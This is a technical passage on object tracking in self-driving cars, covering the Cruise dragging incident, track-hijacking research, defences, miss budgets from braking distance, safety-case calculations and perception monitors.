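The software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute and lost a reliable track only after the Nissan struck her. A person tumbling off a car's roof looks and moves unlike the pedestrians a detector normally encounters, which is a plausible reason for the intermittent tracking.

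The robotaxi eventually braked because it detected occupied space ahead, although it had no accurate track of what was there. Autoware's obstacle points, which reach the planner without passing through the tracker, serve a similar purpose. The robotaxi's detection came too late to prevent the collision. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, but the command came about half a second later than that. With H = 4, registering a person as a new object takes at least 0.3 seconds, which is more than half of that delay.

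Exponent still concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier warnings. The robotaxi had tracked a pedestrian who was standing in a traffic lane with a car approaching her, and the paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. Koopman also argues that the robotaxi should not have "forgotten" a person whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away.

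The tracking error caused further harm after the impact. The robotaxi used the tracked objects around it to determine where it had been hit. The pedestrian was so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the track put her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map caused it to keep looking for a place to stop.

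From this point on, a side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion and the wheel speeds no longer matched. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023 because it could respond wrongly after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

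A longer R would not have been enough to prevent the dragging, because a track that coasts at constant speed would have moved the pedestrian's predicted position away from her real one. When a person's track is deleted close to the car, in an area the sensors cannot cover, the person may still be there, so the car should stay still until a sensor or a human confirms that the space is empty. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) similarly suggests waiting for remote confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian.

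### Wrong labels and positions that look stable

Memory also fails when the detector finds an object in every frame but makes the same mistake about it each time. If it labels a person in a wheelchair as a bicycle in every frame, a majority vote and a Bayesian update both settle on "bicycle". This wrong label looks more reliable than a correct label that flickers, so an engineer can't assume that a stable label is more likely to be right.

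The harm from a wrong label depends on how the rest of the software uses it. Confusing two classes is harmless if the software responds to both with the same caution. Piazzoni and colleagues ask how much it matters that a car mistook a cyclist for a pedestrian if it braked anyway. Cruise's collision response treated every object that wasn't a large object or motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, including objects it could not classify. Exponent therefore found that the intermittent classification had not contributed to the dragging, though the wrong position had.

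A slow drift in position is harder to notice. The Kalman filter from the earlier examples has gains of 0.4 for position and 0.1 for speed, and its gate accepts residuals up to 1.29 m. Suppose the detected position of a car in the next lane slides sideways by 5 cm per frame while the real car drives straight ahead. The filter soon treats the slide as real motion, so the residual never exceeds about 8 cm. After three seconds, the track is 1.5 m from the car and has a false sideways speed of 0.5 m/s. Ignoring ordinary noise, the gate would accept any steady slide of up to almost 8 m/s.

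The filter's uncertainty estimate doesn't reflect lasting detection errors, because the standard equations calculate it from the assumed noise, not the actual errors. A heavy-tailed rule doesn't help either, since it only reduces the influence of large residuals.

Such a drift can arise without an attacker. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a lorry 16 m long, and its detector draws a box around only the part it can see. As the visible part grows from the rear of the lorry to its whole side, the centre of the box moves forward by up to 8 m. If this takes eight seconds, the track gains a false forward speed of 1 m/s, even though each detection is consistent with the one before it. Tracking the rear corner of the box instead of its centre would remove this error. Correcting other drifts requires a measurement from a sensor that is not affected by the same cause, such as a radar reading of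 the lorry's speed.

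## Attacks and faults that make the tracker itself wrong

An error that lasts two or three frames can leave the tracker wrong for two seconds after the detector has recovered. This happens because of the same two rules that normally hide errors, the hit count H and the reserved age R. If a few shifted detections pull a track away from its object, the tracker keeps the wrong track for up to R frames and waits H frames before it adds the right one. An attack that does this is called track hijacking, and Jia and colleagues first described it in 2019.

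### How a few shifted detections hijack a track

Suppose the detector briefly reports a parked car too close to the lane, then recovers. The tracker uses the Kalman filter from the earlier examples, with gains of 0.4 and 0.1, 10 frames a second and a gate that accepts residuals up to 1.29 m. In each bad frame, the detection is 1.2 m closer to the lane than the predicted position, so it passes the gate, moves the track by 0.48 m and adds 1.2 m/s of false speed.

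| Shifted detections in a row | False sideways speed | Distance from prediction to real car in the next frame | Correct detection passes the gate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 m/s | 0.60 m | yes |
| 2 | 2.4 m/s | 1.32 m | no, by 3 cm |
| 3 | 3.6 m/s | 2.16 m | no |

After one bad frame, correct detections pull the track back to the parked car. After three bad frames, the correct detection falls outside the gate, so the tracker rejects it and the track coasts away at 3.6 m/s. The gate widens as the track coasts, but for the first two seconds it doesn't widen fast enough to reach the correct detections. Meanwhile, the tracker treats the parked car as a new object. With H = 4 and R = 6, the car returns to the planner's list in the fourth correct frame, and the tracker deletes the original track, now a ghost about 4 m from the car, in the sixth.

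Jia and colleagues used the longer settings H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second. With these settings, the real object is missing for 6/30 = 0.2 seconds, and the ghost lasts for up to 60/30 = 2 seconds. For most of that time, the planner's list contains both the real object and the ghost. A self-driving car at 20 m/s travels 4 m while the object is missing and up to 40 m before the tracker deletes the ghost.

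The direction of the shift determines which of these effects matters. If a parked car seems to pull out, the ghost may be in the self-driving car's lane for much of the two seconds, long enough to cause an emergency stop. If the car ahead seems to leave the lane, the danger is the 0.2 seconds without a track. A self-driving car closing at 5 m/s gets only 1 m nearer in that time, so the hijack is unlikely to cause a crash if the detector then recovers. The hijack is much more dangerous if the detector keeps missing the car, because the tracker no longer has a track in the right place to coast.

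### What the 2019 tests measured

Jia and colleagues hand-picked 20 clips from a random sample of 100 in Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving videos. In ten clips they tried to move a parked vehicle's track into the road, and in the other ten they tried to move the track of a vehicle ahead off the road. They altered the images digitally and counted an attack as successful if the recovered object no longer matched any existing track.

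The attacks took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames, nearly 100% succeeded, compared with at most 25% for an attack that only hid the object. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Changing H and R made little difference to the number of frames needed, but it changes how long the effects last. The tests had no planner, so they didn't measure how often a car would brake or crash.

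The figure of nearly 100% also assumes that the altered images made the detector report the intended box. In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried the same method against Apollo's tracker. It succeeded in only 24.8% of cases on three detectors and 8.3% on a fourth, YOLOX. The altered image tended to hide the vehicle completely, leave its box where it was or produce several boxes. Controlling the detector was therefore much harder than misleading the tracker. The figure of nearly 100% is more relevant to judging a tracker, because a detector can also produce shifted boxes without an attacker.

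Jia and colleagues also state that an attack that only hides an object must succeed more than 98% of the time to affect the tracker. The figure comes from 59/60 = 98.3%, which is a count of frames. With R = 60, the tracker deletes a track after 60 misses in a row, and 59 are not enough. But if 59/60 is the chance of a miss in each frame, and the frames are independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row is

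(59/60)⁶⁰ = 36%

For a 90% chance of hiding the object in all 60 frames, the attack would need a success rate of 99.8% per frame. A longer attack can work at a lower rate because it has more chances to produce 60 misses in a row. By the earlier formula for waiting times, such a run takes an average of 3.5 seconds to occur at a success rate of 98.3%, 14 seconds at 95% and 3 minutes at 90%. The chance of losing the track therefore falls steadily as the success rate falls, with no threshold at 98%.

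The figure also depends on R. With R = 6, the same count gives 5/6, or 83%. If misses come in long runs, a much lower average is enough. *ControlLoc* and the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) both repeat the 98% figure, but an engineer shouldn't treat it as a general safety margin.

### Later attacks on cameras, lidar and collision warnings

The *ControlLoc* attack used a better method of controlling the detector's box. In digital tests on four detectors and four trackers, it succeeded in 98.1% of cases and took 2.8 frames on average. Apollo's tracker was the hardest to hijack, with a 96.9% success rate and an average of 3.2 frames.

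Ma and colleagues then printed patches 29 inches (74 cm) wide and put them on the back of a real car. Apollo's detector and tracker lost the car's true position in 31 of 40 videos with a patch (77.5%) and in none without one. The attack worked better on a sunlit roof (85%) than inside a parking structure (70%). The researchers also fed false positions based on these tests to Apollo in a simulator. The car made an unnecessary emergency stop in 91% of runs with a false cut-in, and crashed in 71% of runs in which the vehicle ahead seemed to move away. The crash rate is higher than a gap of 0.2 seconds would suggest, but the researchers placed the false tracks directly in the simulator, so it is weak evidence of how often a patch would cause a crash on the road. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

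A patch on a flat surface has to keep working as the viewing angle changes, but Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used that change in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*. As a self-driving car passes a vehicle with their fixed camouflage, the detected box moves further from the real vehicle in each frame, and the vehicle seems to cut in. This steady shift is difficult for a gate to reject, like the slow drift in the overtaking example. The attack led to hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. They added the camouflage digitally to recorded nuScenes scenes, so its effect on a real road is unknown.

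Hallyburton and colleagues showed that a steady shift can also get past a gate in lidar tracking. They simulated false lidar points directly in front of or behind a real car, where the points seemed consistent with the camera image. In a junction scene, they added ten groups of false points over two seconds. The detector reported eight of them as a vehicle, and all eight passed a 99% gate. The resulting track was on course to hit the self-driving car about a second later.

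In a motorway scene, the tracker already had an accurate track of the car ahead. Five groups of false points over one second made that car seem to speed away, although its distance had not changed. Adaptive cruise control would have responded by closing the gap. These two scenes were selected, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds. The researchers also tested the equipment physically, but only with the laser and the target lidar stationary.

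A false speed can also delay a warning to a human driver. In *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020) simulated a car at 27 m/s approaching another at 17 m/s. Without an attack, the driver started braking 1.2 seconds after the warning, with 14.57 m left, and the car needed 12.76 m to avoid a crash. The attack changed only the camera's measurements and delayed the warning by half a second, so the driver started braking with 9.58 m left, too late to avoid a crash.

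The radar measurements were correct throughout, but the filter blended them with the false ones without checking whether they agreed. To make the system show green instead of red for the full half second, the attacker had to be able to change a speed by up to 18 m/s. With a limit of 14 m/s, the attack never produced a green light. The simulation left out the association step, and a gate or a simple comparison with the radar would probably have caught errors of that size.

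Learned trackers are vulnerable too. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) describes attacks on networks that carry object queries from frame to frame, including MOTR. On a newer network, MeMOTR, the strongest attack cut one tracking score from 69.6 to 37.7.

### The same failure without an attacker

Suppose two cars are parked side by side with their centres 2.5 m apart, and the detector puts one box around both for three frames. The box's centre is 1.25 m from each car, so it passes the gate and updates one of the two tracks. After three frames, that track has a false speed of 2.1 m/s towards the other car. When the detector separates the cars again, the track's prediction is 1.34 m from its own car, just outside the gate. The other car's detection matches that car's own track, which leaves the track with the false speed unmatched. It coasts away as a ghost, and the tracker has to register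 its car again.

A size check prevents this case with little computation. The merged box covers about 19 m², and Autoware by default rejects any car detection larger than 12.1 m².

Split detections can also create ghost tracks. If the detector reports a bus as two boxes for at least H frames, one box continues the bus's track and the tracker registers the other as a second vehicle. When the detector goes back to one box, the second track remains for up to R frames. A gap in detection can also separate an object from its track. Jia and colleagues explain that the attack that only hid objects sometimes succeeded because a change of heading during the gap made the object reappear away from its predicted position. An ordinary missed detection at the start of a turn could have the same effect.

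When two objects are close together, their tracks can swap. Suppose two pedestrians 2 m apart are walking towards each other at 1.5 m/s when a parked van hides them for a second. The tracker predicts that each has walked 1.5 m and that they have passed each other. If both stopped as soon as they were hidden, the correct matching puts each person 1.5 m from their predicted position, a total of 3 m. The swapped matching gives 0.5 m each, a total of 1 m, so the tracker chooses it. This does little harm if both people are standing on the pavement, but if one was walking towards the road and the other along it, the prediction module may predict that the wrong person will cross.

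Wang, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, measured how often trackers give one person's identity to another. They filmed pairs of pedestrians whose paths crossed, using cameras on a car and a rooftop. With no attack, six trackers did so in 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the tracker and the scene. A seventh, DeepSORT, did so in 22.5% to 40% of cases.

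One of the pedestrians could raise these rates just by walking in a certain way, such as hurrying up behind the other and then stopping abruptly. The tracker calculates the hurrying pedestrian's next position as if they had kept moving, which puts the prediction near the other pedestrian. This worked in up to 45% of attempts against the six trackers. They followed boxes in a single camera's image, where two people can overlap even if they are metres apart in depth. A tracker that uses positions on the ground should confuse them less often.

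### What each defence costs

In the filter above, two detections at the very edge of the gate are enough to hijack a track however narrow the gate is, because the correct detection must then pass the same gate. Tightening the gate lowers the false speed but also rejects more correct detections. The table compares a tighter gate with two ways of limiting each detection's influence, both combined with the 99% gate.

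| Protection | Shifted detections needed | False speed at that point | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% gate | 2 | 2.6 m/s | rejects a correct detection every 10 seconds |
| 95% gate | 2 | 2.0 m/s | rejects a correct detection every 2 seconds |
| Acceleration limited to 8 m/s² | 3 | 2.4 m/s | reacts late to sudden real movements |
| Heavy-tailed weight, ν = 4 | 4 | 2.5 m/s | corrects a wrong track more slowly |

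Needing four consistent errors instead of two helps against ordinary faults, because a random error is unlikely to recur four times in the same direction. It helps less against a patch that works for seconds at a time.

Limits on plausible motion can be stricter if they depend on the type of object. A car can't slide sideways out of a parking space without also moving forwards or backwards, so a tracker that enforces this could reject many false cut-ins. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024) describes a related method, PercepGuard, which checks whether a tracked object behaves like other objects of its class. Such limits can also reject real objects that move in implausible ways. In the 2023 Cruise collision, another car threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's lane, and any limit based on how people walk would have rejected her true position.

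Appearance matching compares how objects look from frame to frame and can prevent some swaps. In the pedestrian tests by Wang and colleagues, StrongSORT, which combines appearance with motion, never swapped two people unless one of them was deliberately trying to cause a swap. But DeepSORT, which relies mainly on appearance, did worst, even when the two people wore different colours. When two people overlap, each one's box contains part of the other, so the stored appearance can mix the two. Many cars also look alike, which makes them harder to tell apart by appearance.

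StrongSORT was the slowest of the six trackers, and its appearance network gives an attacker another component to target. Wu and colleagues found that OC-SORT, which uses only motion, was about as accurate as StrongSORT in their simulations. Appearance matching did little to stop the *ControlLoc* patches, which hijacked StrongSORT in 97.5% of digital tests.

Agreement between sensors is a stronger check against a camera patch, because the patch doesn't move the lidar points of a parked car. In the motorway scene, where false lidar points change the car's apparent distance, radar is the better check. But requiring sensors to agree before accepting an object would be dangerous, because a real pedestrian detected by only one sensor would never reach the list. It is safer to let a disagreement reduce a detection's influence on an existing track.

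The sensors' clocks must also agree. If two sensors measure an oncoming car 0.1 seconds apart while it approaches at 20 m/s, the measured positions differ by 2 m even though both are correct. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested delayed data on a tracker that combines camera and lidar. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced its tracking accuracy (MOTA) by only 1.4%, but random delays that differed between the sensors reduced it by 60.5%.

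Two other defences have narrower uses. Ma and colleagues found that blurring the camera image weakened the *ControlLoc* attack but also made the detector less accurate. *TrackShield* (2026) limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step. This protects against attacks that flood the tracker with false objects until it can't finish in time. Matching work can grow with the cube of the number of objects, so ten times as many objects may take a thousand times as long to match. The limit would not stop a hijack, which needs only one shifted detection per frame.

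An engineer can shorten the effects of a hijack even without preventing it. If a new detection appears close to where a track was before its speed suddenly changed, and has the same size, it is probably the lost object. The tracker could then register it at once instead of waiting for H hits. With H = 6 at 30 frames a second, this cuts the time the object is missing from the tracker's list from 0.2 seconds to about 0.03.

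The drawback is an occasional false object. If the detector produces one false detection per frame, spread evenly over an area of 100 by 40 m, the chance of one landing within 3 m of a given point during six frames is about 4%. The true figure is probably higher, because false detections tend to cluster around real objects. But a false object near a recently tracked one is usually a smaller risk than a real object missing from the list.

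The ghost remains even after the tracker registers the object again. Reducing R to 5 at 30 frames a second shortens the ghost's life from 2 seconds to 0.17, but the tracker also loses more real objects when the detector briefly misses them. The tracker could use the smaller R only for tracks whose speed changed abruptly just before they lost their detections, but this would also affect a real car that swerves and then disappears behind a lorry.

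The tracker can often use lidar to distinguish the two, with the same free-space check that separates a hidden object from one that has left. If lidar shows that the track's predicted position is empty, the tracker can delete the ghost within a frame or two. A camera-only car has to judge from the image whether the road is visible there, and the patch that caused the hijack may affect that judgement too.

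## Setting a limit on missed frames and checking that it holds

An engineer can use the distance at which a detector first finds an object and the car's stopping distance to work out how many frames the detector may miss. Checking that the detector stays within this limit requires tests on whole sequences of frames, because an average miss rate does not show how the misses are spread over time.

### A budget from the braking distance

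Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph (15.6 m/s) approaches a stopped vehicle and can brake at 6 m/s². Stopping takes v²/2a = 20.4 m. If the detector first finds the vehicle at 45 m, the car can travel another 24.6 m before it has to brake. That takes about 1.6 seconds, or 15 full frames at 10 frames a second. Registration with H = 4 uses four of them, and processing, planning and the build-up of brake pressure use about three more. The detector can therefore miss the vehicle in about eight frames and still leave the car enough room to stop.

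For any other case, rounding the first term down to a whole number,

spare frames = f × (d − v²/2a) / v − H − L

where f is the frame rate, d the distance of the first possible detection and L the other delays in frames. The table uses the same values for f, d, H and L.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Frames before braking must start | Spare frames | Detection range needed with no misses |
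|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 6 m/s² | 10.4 m | 30 | 23 | 18 m |
| 25 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 18.4 m | 23 | 16 | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 6 m/s² | 20.4 m | 15 | 8 | 31 m |
| 35 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 36.0 m | 5 | 2 too few | 47 m |
| 45 mph | 6 m/s² | 33.7 m | 5 | 2 too few | 48 m |
| 45 mph | 3.4 m/s² | 59.5 m | none | 15 too few | 74 m |

Driving 10 mph faster, or braking gently instead of hard, uses up the whole budget. In the last three rows, the car would stop too late even with a perfect detector, so it needs a longer detection range or a lower speed.

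The 45 m distance is also optimistic for some detectors. In road recordings by Wang and colleagues, a slower detector called Faster R-CNN found an unaltered stop sign in every frame from 45 m. YOLO v5 found it in no frames beyond 40 m, in 52% between 30 and 35 m, and in 89% between 25 and 30 m. Counting from 30 m, a car at 35 mph has six frames before it must brake, but registration and the other delays require seven. Wang and colleagues' simulated car did stop in time, so its delays were probably shorter. The formula should therefore use a distance at which detection is dependable in the worst conditions the car may drive in.

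A budget of eight misses also works only if they all come first. The vehicle has to be on the list within 12 frames, and if the hit counter resets at every miss, three misses, in the 4th, 8th and 12th frames, are enough to keep it off. If the detector finds the vehicle in 90% of frames and misses are independent, the vehicle would not be listed in time on 1.7% of approaches. A three-out-of-five rule can fail only if the detector misses the vehicle in at least six of the 12 frames, which would happen on fewer than one approach in 1,000 with the same detector.

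### From single misses to the risk of a crash

The budget says how many misses are too many, but not how likely they are. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculate this as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose a situation in which a perception error could cause a crash.
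2. Work out which sequences of errors would cause it.
3. List the conditions that make those errors more likely, such as rain or a crowded scene.
4. Measure the single-frame error rate in each condition.
5. Convert these rates into the probability of a dangerous sequence, and multiply by how often the situation occurs.

Adding up the results for all situations gives an upper limit on the crash risk from perception errors. When engineers retrain the detector, they have to repeat only the fourth step and recalculate.

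In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h) and starts braking comfortably, at 2.01 m/s², when it is 34.7 m away. Its tracker deletes a track after nine misses in a row, and the car then stops braking and accelerates. The worst moment for this is when the car is 19.65 m from the vehicle and has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. After 0.48 seconds of acceleration at 3.02 m/s², it is travelling at 9.4 m/s with 15.5 m left, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop at its maximum braking of 2.86 m/s². At 10 frames a second, 0.48 seconds rounds up to five frames, so a crash takes 9 + 5 = 14 misses.

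This count applies only if the tracker restores the vehicle as soon as the detector finds it again. With H = 4, the vehicle would stay off the list for three more frames, so about 11 misses could be enough.

Salay and colleagues measured how often a lidar detector missed the car ahead in KITTI. It did so in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. To allow for sampling error, they raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The approach lasts up to 55 frames, and if misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 is

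P = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

where p is the miss rate and C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55. This gives about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 500 for crowded ones. Weighted by how common each kind of scene is, the limit is about one crash in 10,000 approaches. With one approach every 500 m, that is one crash every 5,000 km.

The detector missed fewer cars in the crowded scenes, but those scenes account for almost 90% of that risk because 67 frames leave a wide margin of error. If more data brought the crowded rate down to 6.7% as well, the limit would fall to about one crash in 85,000 approaches. The limit is also cautious because it counts any 14 misses as a crash, even if they are too scattered to delete the track.

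Assuming that misses are independent is much less cautious. If the detector still misses 6.7% of frames, but in runs averaging ten frames, the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 10. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss every frame, and propose a separate formula for them. If the detector never finds 1 in every 1,000 stopped cars, those cars alone add ten times the total calculated risk.

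A direct test avoids the assumption but needs a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one approach in 10,000 contains a dangerous sequence, an engineer must observe about 30,000 approaches with no such sequence. Frames from the same approach do not count as separate evidence. The approaches must also include bad weather and unusual vehicles. The KITTI recordings in the example come from clear summer days in one small city.

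### What the usual tracking scores leave out

Three scores dominate published comparisons of trackers. MOTA subtracts all errors from 100%, and HOTA combines detection accuracy with association accuracy. IDF1 first pairs each object with at most one track for the whole recording, then calculates

IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP counts the frames in which an object's own track covers it. IDFP counts the remaining track entries, and IDFN counts the frames in which an object's own track does not cover it.

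None of the three depends on how long the gaps are, provided the object keeps its identity. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames and is missing from the tracker's output in ten of them, with no other errors.

| | Ten gaps of one frame | One gap of ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| MOTA | 90% | 90% |
| IDF1 | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| HOTA | 90% | 90% |
| Longest gap | 0.1 s | 1 s |
| Distance travelled in it at 35 mph | 1.6 m | 15.6 m |

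Like MOTA, the other two scores ignore how close an object is to the car. *SpOT* (2022) also points out that MOTA is often highest when the tracker reports relatively few of the real objects. An engineer who tunes for the highest MOTA may therefore discard weak detections that would have kept a real pedestrian on the list.

*nuScenes* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, adds two measures that come closer to what a planner needs. Track initialization duration is the time from an object's first appearance until the tracker first reports it. Longest gap duration is the longest time an object goes unreported, or its entire time in view if the tracker never reports it. When the paper compared three detectors using the same tracking method, the camera-based detector had the shortest gaps, even though its overall tracking score was 4.5%, against 17.9% for the best lidar detector. But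 its tracks were the most fragmented, so it would be a worse choice for estimating the speed of a crossing pedestrian.

These measures are of limited use for checking a budget. They are averages over all tracks, so a few very long gaps among thousands of short ones can leave them almost unchanged. The dataset also has only two annotated frames a second, so a run of eight misses at 10 frames a second may include just one annotated frame.

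Better measures come directly from the budget. The limits in this table are for the car at 35 mph with hard braking, H = 4 and R = 6.

| Measure | Where to measure it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest miss run | raw detections, by distance and condition | 8 frames before registration, 5 after |
| Time to register | from the frame in which the object comes into view | on the list by the time it is 25 m away |
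| Ghost track duration | from the frame in which the object leaves | 0.6 s in the car's lane |
| Collisions and emergency stops | simulation with the planner running | no more than with perfect detections |

The time to register has to be counted from when the object comes into view. Counting from the first detection would leave out any earlier misses.

Breaking the results down by distance and condition can show where a tracker fails. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), a dataset from autonomous racing, reports tracking results by maximum distance and finds few identity switches or broken tracks within 80 m. Many of the failures came when the self-driving car itself turned quickly, so the results should also be broken down by its rate of turn, along with conditions such as rain and darkness.

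### Injecting misses on purpose

Recorded drives contain few long miss runs near the braking point, so an engineer has to create them. The two-state Markov model of misses makes it easy to vary the length of the runs while the miss rate stays the same. For a miss rate of 10%:

| Average miss run | Chance that a miss follows a hit | Chance that a hit follows a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 frames | 10% | 90% |
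| 2 frames | 5.6% | 50% |
| 5 frames | 2.2% | 20% |
| 10 frames | 1.1% | 10% |
| 20 frames | 0.6% | 5% |

If collisions increase from row to row, the length of the runs is the cause, since nothing else has changed.

Removing detections before they reach the tracker tests the tracker and the planner together, while removing objects from the finished list, as in the experiments by Piazzoni and colleagues, tests only the planner. Running both tests shows how much of the protection comes from the tracker.

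*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) used the second approach in 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. About half of the simulations altered the information the control software received about the crossing vehicles.

| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times |
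| Blind region | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 times |
| Nonexistent vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 times |
| Distances scaled up or down | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

They also injected errors in two time patterns. In the intermittent pattern, the program chose at random whether to inject the error in each cycle, about 70 times a second. In the permanent pattern, it chose once per run, and any error it injected lasted the whole run. With the same probability setting, both patterns affect the same average share of cycles, so comparing them isolates the effect of duration. But the streaks of errors that defeat a tracker last roughly half a second to a few seconds, which falls between these two extremes. The control software was also much simpler than a real planner, so the ranking of the errors is a better guide than the exact odds.

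Injecting missed frames at random times wastes most of a test, because a run of 14 misses is harmless if no vehicle is ahead. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes an injection program with four settings: the variable to change, the size of the error, the event that triggers it and its duration. For a tracker, the trigger can be the distance to the object. An engineer could start runs of 1 to 20 missed frames at every 5 m from 45 m down to 5 m. With ten repetitions, that takes 1,800 short simulations, which would show which run lengths cause a crash at each distance.

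Injecting random hardware faults is a poor way to check the limit on missed frames. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), 2,400 faults injected into a graphics processor changed the car's driving commands in only 1.9% of cases and never made the car unsafe. They caused the car to misclassify objects far less often, and no misclassification changed a command. Such tests help check the hardware, but they hardly exercise the rules for adding and deleting tracks.

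Tests with injected errors also cannot replace tests with the real detector, which may fail in ways nobody thought to inject. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) varied simulated scenes to find weaknesses in Apollo's own perception. In one collision, Apollo detected a pedestrian only unsteadily until about half a second before impact. In another, it never detected a deer at a junction.

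*ICSFuzz* (2024) found that the collision detectors in driving simulators sometimes fail to report a crash. Logging the smallest distance between the car and every other object provides a second check and also reveals near misses.

### When good tracking conceals a failing detector

A tracker can keep the planner's list almost perfect while the detector gets worse. Suppose dirt on a lens lowers the detection rate for the car ahead from 90% to 80%. With R = 6 and independent misses, the tracker would lose that car only about once every half hour, so the list would probably look flawless in a ten-minute test drive.

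The remedy is to log raw detections as well as tracks, and to count how often tracks coast. The share of coasting frames doubles from 10% to 20% as soon as the lens gets dirty. With 20 tracked objects, one minute contains 12,000 chances for a miss. Expected misses rise from 1,200 to 2,400, while random variation is only about 140 to 170, even if the misses come in runs averaging ten frames. An alarm set at 15% would therefore reliably distinguish a dirty lens from a clean one within a minute.

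A sudden failure needs a faster alarm. If the detector independently misses each of five neighbouring objects 10% of the time, it misses all five in the same frame about once in three hours. Five neighbouring tracks that start coasting together are therefore a strong sign of a shared cause, such as glare. Both alarms should leave out objects hidden behind something else, because traffic jams would otherwise set them off.

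*Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) used disagreement between tracker and detector to find individual misses without human labels. The tracker followed each car's image from one frame to the next, so it could often locate a car that the detector had missed. The method flagged a possible miss whenever no detection overlapped a track by at least half. A classifier then decided whether a car was really there, using features such as the track's position, size and overlap with other tracks. A second version compared the left and right images of a stereo camera instead.

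The researchers trained the system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI with three detectors. The scores are average precision, where 1 is perfect.

| Detector | All disagreements flagged | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The simple rule worked best with the best detector, which suggests it should also work well with newer ones. The classifier took 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to run in a moving car. With the RRC detector, the tracking version flagged 1,335 misses and the stereo version 1,509, but they had only 493 in common, so it is worth running both.

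These scores cover only disagreements between the tracks and the detector. If the detector never finds an object, the object has no track, so neither this method nor an alarm that counts coasting tracks can flag the miss. Lidar or radar returns in the car's path that belong to no track can reveal some of these objects.

Ramanagopal and colleagues also plotted the flagged misses on a map of Oxford. At several junctions, misses were flagged about twice as often as at others that looked similar. A fleet operator could use such a map to choose where to collect training data or where to slow its cars down.

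### Monitors that predict misses

Other monitors use the detector's input or internal signals to estimate whether it is likely to be missing something. In principle, they can warn about objects that have never had a track.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal statistics from four frames, half a second apart. The monitor estimates whether the detector is missing at least one road user in a strip 11 m wide and 50 m long in front of the car. In the nuScenes test scenes, the detector missed at least one such road user in 15% of frames.

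| Share of bad frames the monitor catches | Good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the last setting, the alarm would be on in almost four frames out of five, and only 18% of those frames would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. Using four frames instead of one lowered the last figure slightly, from 82% to 76%. The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more high scores. The monitor predicted misses half a second ahead about as well as it detected current ones. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that lasting errors may partly explain this.

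Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, instead used rules that a person can read. Their monitor groups driving conditions by weather, road type, time of day and image quality, and learns in which groups a camera detector is unreliable. The rules are fuzzy, which means a scene can belong partly to a group. The monitor found ten groups and marked the detector as unreliable in two, one of them clear nights on city streets with very dark, low-contrast images.

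This is useful as a description of where the detector works, but it did poorly as an alarm. Salvi and colleagues tested it on about 2,300 images and counted a single missed object as dangerous if it lay within a set region of the image. The monitor raised false alarms in only 3% of images, but it caught none of the roughly 11 dangerous misses. A neural network caught most of them but raised false alarms in 77% of images. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the detector already being fairly reliable in the test conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, because every other monitor they tried, including one that guessed at random, caught some dangerous misses in the same images.

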